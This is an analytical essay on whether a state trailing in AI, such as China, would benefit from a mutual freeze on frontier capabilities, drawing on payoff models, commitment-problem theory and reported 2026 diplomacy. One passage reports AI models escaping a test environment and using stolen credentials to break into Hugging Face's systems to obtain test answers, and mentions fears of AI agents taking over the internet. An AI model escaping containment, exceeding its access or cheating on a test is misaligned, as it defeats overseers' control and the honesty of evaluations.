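# Incentives for a technologically trailing state to accept a freeze on advanced AI capabilities

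## The proposal and the choice it puts to the state behind

A freeze on advanced AI capabilities is a proposed agreement between rival states not to build artificial intelligence more capable than the best each already has. Each side would keep its existing systems. People usually have the United States and China in mind. American companies have the most capable models, known as the frontier, and Chinese companies are some way behind.

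A freeze is awkward because it would keep the country in front (the leader) ahead and the other country (the follower, or trailing state) behind. The follower might still agree to one because it fears what a race would lead to or expects to lose anyway. It might equally refuse because it thinks it can still catch up. Most of the disagreement on this subject is about how large a few quantities are, so it helps to set them out before turning to the competing views.

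### What would stop and what would go on

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an AI pause between two rival countries, divides AI companies' use of compute (chips, data centres and the electricity that feeds them) into three kinds: inference, which serves customers with existing models; capability research, which runs experiments and trains new models in order to build stronger ones; and safety research, which tries to keep models from doing damage. A freeze would stop capability research. Gan says it must also stop "capability-enhancing adoption", which would presumably include a company using its existing models to design better ones.

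Under a freeze, hospitals, banks and armies could keep using their existing models and find new uses for them. Safety research would continue, and most advocates want a freeze mainly to give that research time to catch up. Chip factories could also keep running, as they do in Gan's model, where each country's compute doubles every six months whether or not its laboratories are pausing. A freeze on capabilities does not require a cap on chips, though a stricter agreement could include one.

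The line between what is permitted and what is forbidden is less clear than this suggests. One of the simplest proposed rules comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The government would order companies to spend all of their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. Even then, the group concedes, companies might stockpile training data, and engineers would keep finding ways to run the same model more cheaply. The rule would also block safety research that needs compute. Exempting that research would be hard because most research probably mixes safety and capability work, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. The group proposes making companies publish nearly everything they do as safety research, so that nobody gains a private advantage from it.

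A freeze would also let a country with more chips run more copies of its frozen models, which matters more to a follower than to a leader. Two countries could both comply with every term of a freeze while the gap in the practical effect of their AI kept growing.

### Freezes, ceilings and pacing

People use "pause", "slowdown" and "freeze" loosely, but the differences matter a lot to the state behind. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a test of AI ability, the follower's best scores 88, and both have been gaining two points a month.

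The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores at one date, here 12 points. The calendar lag is the time since the leader passed the follower's current score of 88, here six months. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach 100 if the leader stopped there today.

The time the follower takes to catch up after the leader stops generally differs from the six-month lag. Some of the follower's progress comes from its own research, and some comes from the leader through published papers, copied methods or leaks, which Gan calls diffusion. Suppose that 0.4 of the follower's two points a month come from its own research and 1.6 from diffusion, and that diffusion shrinks in proportion to the gap because there is less left to copy. Six months after the leader stops, the follower is still almost four points behind, and it draws level after about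 twelve months. Gan's main scenario also has a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters offered them as judgments, not measurements.

Under a *freeze*, the leader stays at 100 and the follower at 88, so the gap remains 12 points. The other two measures change. The calendar lag grows by a month every month, reaching thirty months after two years, even though neither model has changed. Catch-up time falls, because the follower keeps adding chips and could move faster if it ever broke the agreement. In Gan's scenario, it drops from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Describing a freeze as keeping China "six months behind" therefore relies on calendar lag, the measure that fits a freeze worst.

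A *common ceiling* sets the same maximum level of AI ability for both sides, so a state that is behind at signing still has room to advance. With a ceiling at 100, the leader stops at once and the follower may gain the remaining 12 points, which takes it about a year in the example. With a ceiling at 130, both may advance. The best-developed such proposal is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan summarises. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters.

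*Pacing* means advancing more slowly than one could, without stopping. Besides the outright stop described above, the AI Futures Project has several versions of pacing. Companies might have to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety work, leaving at most 5 percent for making models stronger. Or they might have to do their AI research with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group's preferred version would cap the risk of catastrophe that a company may run in any month, as estimated by outside assessors, and let the company decide how to stay under the cap. Leicht and Singer (2026), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry has not settled which of these "paced" development means.

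The effect of pacing on the follower depends on who slows down. If only the leader does, the follower narrows the gap, though more slowly than one might expect. The AI Futures Project argues that American pacing would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or distil (train their own models on the outputs of).

### How the question became practical in 2026

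The idea of pausing AI dates back at least to an open letter of 2023, but for most of the time since, few of the companies that would have to pause supported it. Two developments in 2026 changed attitudes. First, AI models had begun to do much of the work of building the next models, which raised the prospect of recursive self-improvement, with each generation producing its successor faster than people could follow. Second, in July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to take the answers to a test they were taking.

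On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that soon had 1,171 signatures. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They warned that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and noted that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, so that the option would exist if the world needed it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

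On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons, the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents with the same bad aims but more ability might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. His plan had three steps, not necessarily in order. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified. Amodei thought an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

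Amodei did not propose a freeze. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

In the September essay, Amodei also made a second request that bears directly on the follower's choice. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Such limits are called export controls. Amodei argued that the United States could take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead. Chinese ministries saw the package differently and rejected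 it within days.

The two governments were already talking by then. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Beijing in May, and officials were preparing a session on AI to precede Xi's visit to Washington in September. Expectations were low. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, as saying on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was justifying American policy with a forecast about China, the trailing state. If the forecast is wrong, the policy loses much of its justification.

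The same think tank proposed five results for the September talks, including an emergency line between the capitals, a shared definition of a genuine security threat from AI, and a standing group to discuss pacing. The summit produced the emergency line and a forum. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The announcement did not make clear what would count as an incident. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), includes both the channel and the dialogue but keeps the term "artificial intelligence".

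Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for an hour, during a regional economic summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite new friction over American chip restrictions. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would use the new dialogue to share methods for testing AI systems (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to the official Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it always under human control, while Trump spoke of cooperation in "super intelligence" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong, ed., 2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*,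 Euronews, 2026). Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling an interviewer that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

None of these agreements limits what either country may train. A freeze is therefore much stricter than anything the two governments have agreed to, and stricter than what Amodei or the July signatories asked for. It is still the right case for studying the follower's incentives, because it requires the follower to give up the most. A state that would accept a freeze would very likely also accept a ceiling that lets it advance.

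### The follower's comparison

Put yourself in the position of the government that is behind. It has to compare two futures. In one, both countries freeze. In the other, both race. Each future comes with some risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, some share of influence over what follows if there is no catastrophe, and some cost. The follower gains from the freeze if

(1 − p₀)(Y + sZ) − d ≥ (1 − p₂)(Y + rZ) − c

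The left side is the value of the freeze. Y is the value the follower's government places on survival alone, with no special influence over the world. Z is the extra value of full strategic control, roughly the power to shape events that comes with having the strongest AI. Under a freeze the follower holds a share *s* of that control, so it gets Y + sZ if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one, which happens with probability p₀. It bears *d*, the cost of pausing, either way. The right side has the same form for racing, where the follower expects a share *r* of control, the probability of catastrophe is p₂, and the cost is *c*. The subscript on p is the number of countries that are advancing.

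The inequality adapts the payoffs in Gan's model but allows *s* and *r* to differ. Gan gives each country the same share of control whether both cooperate or both race, so *s* equals *r*. A pause that lowers both risk and cost then automatically benefits each country, which lets Gan focus on the model's main question, how to stop the parties from cheating. But the assumption also excludes the follower's main objection. A government that believes it is closing the gap will say that a freeze leaves it with a smaller share than it would have won by racing. Separate values for *s* and *r* make it possible to include that objection in the model.

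Gan's illustrative numbers are Y = 1, Z = 4, p₀ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.4, d = 0.2 and c = 0.8, with *r* at one half. Racing is then worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8, or 1.0. The freeze is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4s) − 0.2, or 0.7 + 3.6s. The follower accepts if *s* is at least 0.3 ÷ 3.6, or about 0.08. A state that expected half of all control from racing would therefore accept a freeze that gave it a twelfth of all control. The share is this low almost entirely because the example assumes that racing is both very dangerous and expensive. The table shows the results under different assumptions, with Y and Z held fixed.

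| Risk of catastrophe, freeze / race | Costs | Expected share from racing (*r*) | Smallest share the follower would accept (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 40% | racing costs 0.6 more | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 10% / 40% | equal | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% / 20% | equal | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 10% / 20% | equal | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 10% / 20% | equal | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| equal | equal | 0.5 | 0.50 |

If a race adds only ten percentage points of risk and costs no more than a freeze, the follower wants 0.42, nearly as much as it expected from racing. If the race adds neither risk nor cost, survival no longer affects the comparison and the condition becomes *s* ≥ *r*, meaning the follower signs only if the freeze leaves it at least as well placed as the race would.

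A freeze could also bring greater losses than racing, because the state would go without whatever stronger models would have done for medicine or economic growth. A government might count that loss in *d*. In the third row of the table, if losses from the freeze exceeded those from racing by 0.3, the smallest acceptable share would rise from 0.42 to 0.50, which would cancel the whole benefit of the lower risk.

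The values matter as much as the risks. With Y = 1 and Z = 4, full control is worth four times as much as survival without it, which describes an ambitious government. Swapping the two numbers while keeping the rest of the third row lowers the threshold to zero, so a government that cared four times as much about survival as about control would accept a freeze that left it no control. Nobody knows which description fits Beijing better. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, and the other numbers are illustrative too. They are useful for seeing the direction and size of each quantity's effect, but not for predicting what China would do.

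These are the follower's own estimates, so a risk of 40 percent will not persuade a government that believes the risk is 2 percent, even if 40 is correct. The risk also includes catastrophes that begin in the other country's laboratories, so a follower with complete faith in its own engineers could still have a high p₂. The comparison assumes that both sides keep the agreement. It leaves out the cost of inspections, which Gan assigns to both countries, and the possibility that one of them secretly continues development.

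Each of the main views of the follower's incentives is a claim about one or more of these terms. Those who think a freeze would lock China into second place hold that *s* is well below *r*. Those who think China would gain from one reply that *r* is lower than Chinese leaders hope, because the leading state is pulling away, or that p₂ is high enough to outweigh the difference between *r* and *s*. Others expect China to sign and then keep closing the gap, by permitted means or otherwise, so that its eventual share would differ from the *s* written into the agreement. Those who say that everything depends on the terms of the agreement regard *s* and *d* as things negotiators can change, for instance by replacing the freeze with a common ceiling or by relaxing export controls. Export controls affect both sides of the inequality. They lower what China can expect from a race, which makes a freeze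 look better by comparison, but if they stay in force during the freeze, they also lower China's share under it.

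## The view that a freeze locks in second place

A government that is behind has reason to refuse a freeze because it would be agreeing to stay behind, with a smaller share of control (*s*) than it might win by racing (*r*). Chinese officials, academics and executives made several versions of this argument after Amodei published his plan for pacing in September 2026. His plan combined slower development with tighter limits on China's access to chips, rather than offering a plain mutual freeze, and much of what they said was about the chip limits.

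### Chinese reactions to the slowdown proposals

On 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the calls for a slowdown from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that all parties should develop AI openly and inclusively, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern it (official transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026). He did not say whether China would slow down.

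Some coverage pairs that reply with a harsher statement from the commerce ministry, which accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". The ministry issued that statement on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, to reject American accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models on an industrial scale (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The statement did not address a slowdown, and it also offered talks on equal terms. It is good evidence of what the ministry would suspect behind an American offer, but weaker evidence of how the ministry would respond to one.

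The bluntest reactions appeared in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying that when a lead gets harder to keep, "you want everyone else to slow down". Ma did not expect any company to slow its own work. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, who works at a trade research academy, complained instead that Americans assume other countries will treat the United States as it would treat them. Zhou wanted more coordination among the major economies, which is not an argument against an agreement.

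Qi's article also attributes the same aim, holding China back, to the American officials who oppose a slowdown and the executives who want one. If both positions are evidence of the same motive, it is hard to see what could count against the claim. These experts also give the motive too much weight. Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong dismissed Amodei's essay as an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead". Even if Babic is right, China could still gain from a slowdown, because an offer made out of self-interest can benefit the other side too.

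Opposition had not softened much by December. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace. Kanchwala (2026) reports both statements in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Leading Chinese technology companies had already opposed the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, according to China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023).

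The government itself has been more careful. On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China would agree to a global, verifiable pause that included China. Mao Ning, another spokesperson, neither agreed nor refused. She said that China had noted the remarks, that safeguards against loss of control should be improved in good time, and that China supported discussing AI safety at the United Nations. Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制* ("Does China support countries working together on ways to pause AI?", 2026) reports the exchange. Her reply was the closest any Chinese official in these exchanges came to addressing a mutual freeze.

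### How a freeze would favour the leader

Without a freeze, the leading company keeps its advantage only until a rival matches its model, which may take months. A freeze would preserve that advantage for as long as the agreement lasted. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, called the slowdown proposal a way to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers".

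The leader would also keep its larger stock of chips. The Global Times reporters cite some of Anthropic's recent commitments for computing power as proof of insincerity. These include $45 billion to the data-centre company Nscale and more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. For the follower, the bigger worry is that all those chips could keep running existing models.

Suppose the leader has five units of compute and the follower one, and both stocks double every six months, the rate in Gan's model. After two years they have 80 and 16. The ratio is still five to one, but the difference has grown from 4 units to 64. The follower has lost nothing if influence depends on each country's share of total compute, but a great deal if it depends on how much extra work the leader's AI can do, for example in cyber operations.

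American companies could also keep selling the better models during a freeze, knowing that no rival was allowed to overtake them, and spend the profits on more data centres. This is probably the weakest part of the case. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi say that recent Chinese models were close to the American frontier while being free to download and much cheaper to run. A seller of cheap models that are nearly as good might do well in a frozen market, since the expensive ones could no longer extend their lead.

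Finally, the leader could use its position to shape the rules. Liu Dian of Fudan University told the Global Times that audits and safety tests would burden later entrants more than established companies, which can absorb the cost. Something similar could happen between governments, which would have to renew the freeze, interpret it and eventually decide how to end it. The leader would enter each negotiation with more compute and money. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have let the United States keep its atomic bombs until international controls were working.

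### The commitment problem

The leader could promise not to exploit any of this. The difficulty is that nobody could hold it to the promise.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour today's division once it can demand more, because no court can enforce the deal. The weakening state foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

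Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that, roughly, bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state cannot offer enough today to make up for what the other will lose tomorrow. Suppose two states are dividing a prize of 100, of which 20 is available now and 80 later. A war now would settle who gets the whole prize, give each side an even chance of winning, and leave each side 10 worse off. Fighting now is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to the weakening state.

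If the weakening state waits and its chance of winning falls to 20 percent, a later war would be worth only 0.2 × 80 − 10 = 6 to it, so the rising state would need to offer it no more than 6 later. Even if the rising state hands over all 20 today, peace yields 26, and the weakening state fights. If its chance would fall only to 45 percent, peace could yield up to 46, and a deal is possible. The rising state would promise more of the later 80 to avoid a war, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

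For a trailing state, refusing a freeze and continuing to race corresponds to fighting now. Fearon's example of Finland in 1939 is a closer parallel. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. On this view, a trailing state that stops its research also gives up bargaining power, because some of that power comes from its ability to catch up.

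The comparison from the previous section roughly shows how much trust the follower would need. If racing carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and a freeze 10 percent, costs are equal, and the follower expects to gain half of all control by racing, it needs a share of at least 0.42 to sign. Suppose the leader promises a share of 0.45 but could later rewrite the terms to cut this to 0.30. The follower should then sign only if it thinks the leader is at least 78 percent likely to keep its word.

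Inspections would not protect a trailing state from a leader that obeyed every term of a freeze until renewal and then demanded new ones, because inspectors would have no violation to find. They might catch the secret violations that worry Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead, and argues that a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating.

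Still, inequality alone does not create a commitment problem. Powell's mechanism requires a shift in power, which a freeze is meant to prevent. If the leader is no stronger after two years than it was at signing, it has no more leverage to rewrite the terms. In Gan's scenario, power shifts toward the follower, whose catch-up time falls by more than half over a two-year freeze. The follower could threaten to resume development, and that threat would become more credible over time, so the leader would have more reason than the follower to worry about the other side breaking its promises.

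The lock-in argument therefore holds only if the leader grows stronger during the freeze or it becomes harder for the follower to leave.

### A freeze combined with export controls

Gan assumes that the two countries' compute grows at the same rate, but export controls could slow the follower's growth during a freeze. Suppose the leader again starts with five units and the follower with one, but the leader's stock doubles every six months while the follower's doubles only once a year. After two years the leader has 80 units and the follower has 4, so the ratio has grown from five to one to twenty to one. The follower would then find it much harder to race again, even though it had kept every term of the agreement.

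Amodei was open about wanting an effect of this kind. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as writing that his proposed restrictions, if carried out well, could slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In the same article, Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, points out the contradiction between asking China to cooperate on pacing and cutting off its chips to increase the American lead. His objection seems right as far as it goes. A trailing state that reads both parts of the plan has little reason to expect its position to hold steady.

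The history makes such promises harder to believe. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) traces nearly a decade of growing restrictions on Chinese technology, from the first Trump administration's measures against the telecoms company Huawei through the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy. Washington has sometimes relaxed these restrictions, but researchers at Fudan University interpret even its policy of approving selected chip sales as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a stable supply of advanced computing power.

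But the controls would hurt China in a race too, so they count against a freeze only if they would do more harm under a freeze. They might, because a follower in a race can partly make up for missing chips with better training methods and by learning from the leader's models. A freeze would forbid that work and leave the two countries competing mainly on how many copies of their models they can run, where the follower is weakest. This objection would be much weaker if the controls ended when the freeze was signed.

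### The right to development

Another objection is that a freeze would be unfair. The UN General Assembly declared development a human right in 1986, and poorer countries have long argued that rules should not stop them from following the path rich countries took. Climate negotiators accepted a version of this argument in 1992, when they agreed that countries had "common but differentiated responsibilities".

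Chinese officials apply similar language to AI. Two days before Guo's reply, at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Xi proposed an initiative for open-source AI and promised to help other developing countries benefit equally from new technologies, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xin Qiang of Fudan University put the objection to a freeze more directly, saying that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" or hold back other countries' development, as Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

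This argument is easier to make for Kenya or Bangladesh than for China, which has the world's second-strongest AI industry and would keep it. Existing models would stay in use everywhere, but a country with few doctors might lose more than a rich country would by going without stronger ones. China can say it is defending such countries, but a catastrophe they had no part in causing could also harm them.

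The argument can support a common ceiling on capabilities as well as an unrestricted race. An opinion article in China Daily says that countries with advanced AI bear a greater responsibility to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence, and that it would be better "to slow down a bit" for the sake of safety. If the leaders owe more restraint, they should stop first while others continue up to some limit, which would perhaps eventually bind China too.

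### What the follower must expect from racing

This view assumes that the follower would do better by racing. If the gap would otherwise widen, a freeze keeps the follower from falling further behind, and second place may be the best result available to it.

Suppose a freeze would leave the follower with a share of 0.35. If racing added no risk and cost the same as a freeze, the follower should refuse only if it expected a share above 0.35 from the race. With the risks used above, 10 percent for a freeze and 20 percent for a race, that threshold rises to about 0.43. A follower that expected 0.2 from racing should sign in either case, even though the agreement would keep it behind.

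The Global Times experts avoid this difficulty by saying that China is catching up. Qi cites a Stanford estimate that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk to 2.7 percent. If that is right, a freeze would lock in a disadvantage of only 2.7 percent in the models themselves. A gap that small makes refusal attractive mainly to a government that expects to overtake the leader or worries about chips. The trend matters more here than the size of the gap, and estimates of both differ widely.

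Even if the gap is widening, defenders of refusal can reply that a few bad years need not decide the contest. Amodei expects AI to matter most geopolitically within three to five years, but a government that thinks the competition will last for decades can accept falling behind for a while. Suppose China expects a share of 0.2 if the contest ends soon and 0.7 if it lasts long enough for its industry to catch up. Given the same risks and a share of 0.35 under a freeze, it should refuse if it thinks a long contest is at least 45 percent likely. Few people could say confidently whether the true probability is 30 percent or 60 percent.

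China also has reasons to expect its position to improve. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which would help if power became the main limit on data centres. Amir also points to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which produced 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone after Washington tightened its controls. The controls therefore did not stop Chinese progress, but making a phone processor several years behind the best does not show that China can catch up and produce a competitive supply of AI chips.

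Status is harder to quantify. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a "once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power", and that China does not need American permission to speed up or slow down. A government with this view may prefer racing and coming second to signing an agreement that makes it second. Beijing may also care a good deal about who writes the rules, as well as what they are. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members and without the United States.

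The case for refusing a freeze is also stronger if the danger from AI is small, but some supporters of refusal are unsure that it is. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in October that people in China probably sense the risks of AI less than Americans do. According to 快科技's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a report on the American calls for a slowdown, Xu thought Chinese companies should catch up first, and that once they reached a high enough level they would feel the risks themselves and judge them as the American companies do. On that reasoning, a follower would not agree to stop until it had caught up.

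Xu may be right about how companies come to believe in a danger, but waiting to experience it is a poor plan if it arrives suddenly. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that developers might get no advance notice that a model was about to exceed its limits, as Kanchwala reports. An accident at the frontier can also affect a follower that has not reached it. The models in the Hugging Face break-in were American, and a Chinese company helped to deal with the damage. After the break-in, the columnist Zhou Shuchun wrote in China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) that fears of AI outrunning human control were "not entirely unfounded".

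## The view that the state behind gains from a freeze

Some supporters of a pause expect China to favor one because the state that is losing a race has more reason than the leader to call it off. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the Plan A scenario, argues that China shares many American worries about AI but is also losing, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". A character in Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* says of the Chinese that "they're losing the race, so their incentive to pause is stronger than ours".

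A freeze would keep China in second place, though, so China would gain only if it escaped something worse, such as falling further behind or suffering the effects of an accident in an American laboratory. Plan A might produce a tie instead, because it would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* explains.

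### What a likely loser gives up

A state with little chance of winning gives up little by agreeing not to race. Aarne and Petrie (2025) model this idea as a simple game in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other countries what the chips had been doing. In the game, two rival blocs decide whether to join a treaty that relies on such chips.

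Each bloc gets a value of 1 if both join. If they race instead, the winner gets U(W) and the loser gets nothing, while a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. A bloc whose chance of winning is *q* therefore expects the race to be worth

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × q

where P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe. It should join if the result is less than 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. They base the risk on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate for outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. They use a higher figure because those researchers allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate. With these numbers, a bloc should join if its chance of winning is below 74 percent.

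In the game, unequal starting points change *q*, the chance of winning. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning and the follower 20 percent. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, to the leader, but only 0.27 to the follower. The treaty would leave the leader 0.08 worse off and the follower 0.73 better off. Aarne and Petrie say that joining could benefit even a bloc with an 80 percent chance of winning. In their example, such a bloc does slightly better by racing, but it would do better by joining if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 percent.

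The leader's reluctance is a problem for this argument. If the American government put the risk at 2 percent, it should stay out of the treaty whenever it thought its chance of winning was above 68 percent. Even at a risk of 10 percent, both blocs want the treaty only if the follower still has at least a 26 percent chance of winning. A follower with worse odds would be more eager to sign, but the leader would be less likely to offer it a treaty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could then make concessions to bring the leader in. In the example, the follower has nine times as much to gain as the leader has to lose, so it could make concessions and still come out ahead.

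But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the value of 1 for each side assumes "a very equal agreement". Chinese critics of a freeze deny that China would get one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also expects China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. If a freeze left the United States with better models and more chips, it might be worth only 0.5 to China. A follower with a 20 percent chance of winning should still sign, because 0.5 is more than 0.27, but one with a chance above 37 percent should refuse. The argument therefore still holds under an unequal agreement, but only for a state that knows it is well behind.

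A more equal agreement would bring China in but might lose the United States. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A would attract China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

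Aarne and Petrie also treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. They admit this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. This assumption affects the follower most, because it is the likely loser. If losing is worth 0.4 instead of 0, the value of racing rises from 0.27 to 0.56 for the follower, but only from 1.08 to 1.15 for the leader. The follower should then reject a freeze worth 0.5. However, a government that could tolerate losing a race could presumably tolerate second place under a freeze too, so it might also value the freeze at more than 0.5.

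### A gap that could widen

The follower's chance of winning could shrink if the race continues and AI speeds up its own development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this speed-up may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. More than half the participants in the 2023 survey saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

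When progress speeds up, the same delay produces a larger gap. In the earlier example, both sides gained two points a month and the follower was 12 points, or six months, behind. Suppose both eventually speed up to ten points a month, with the follower still reaching each level six months after the leader. The gap would then be 60 points, whereas a freeze signed before the acceleration would have held it at 12.

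It is less clear that a lead of 60 points would be decisive. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, leaving the rival without a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report both this fear and the doubts about it. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. New inventions also have to be procured and produced before they change the balance of power. If the doubters are right, a follower can tolerate falling behind for a while, so it gains less from preventing a wider gap.

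A trailing state should want to sign a freeze before progress accelerates, but the best evidence that it is losing would come afterwards. By then the leader might be too confident of winning to still want a deal.

### A trust dilemma between equals

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence, using two assumptions they take from Americans who want to win the race. The first is that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand the stakes and put their own survival first. A government that expects its rival to gain such an advantage may go to war to prevent it. Developers in a hurry are also more likely to lose control of what they build, which would be disastrous if the system could defeat other countries' armies.

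They also warn that superintelligence would give a few people overwhelming power at home and could end American democracy. This risk will not persuade Beijing to sign a freeze, although a Chinese leader might have his own reasons to worry about who would control such a system.

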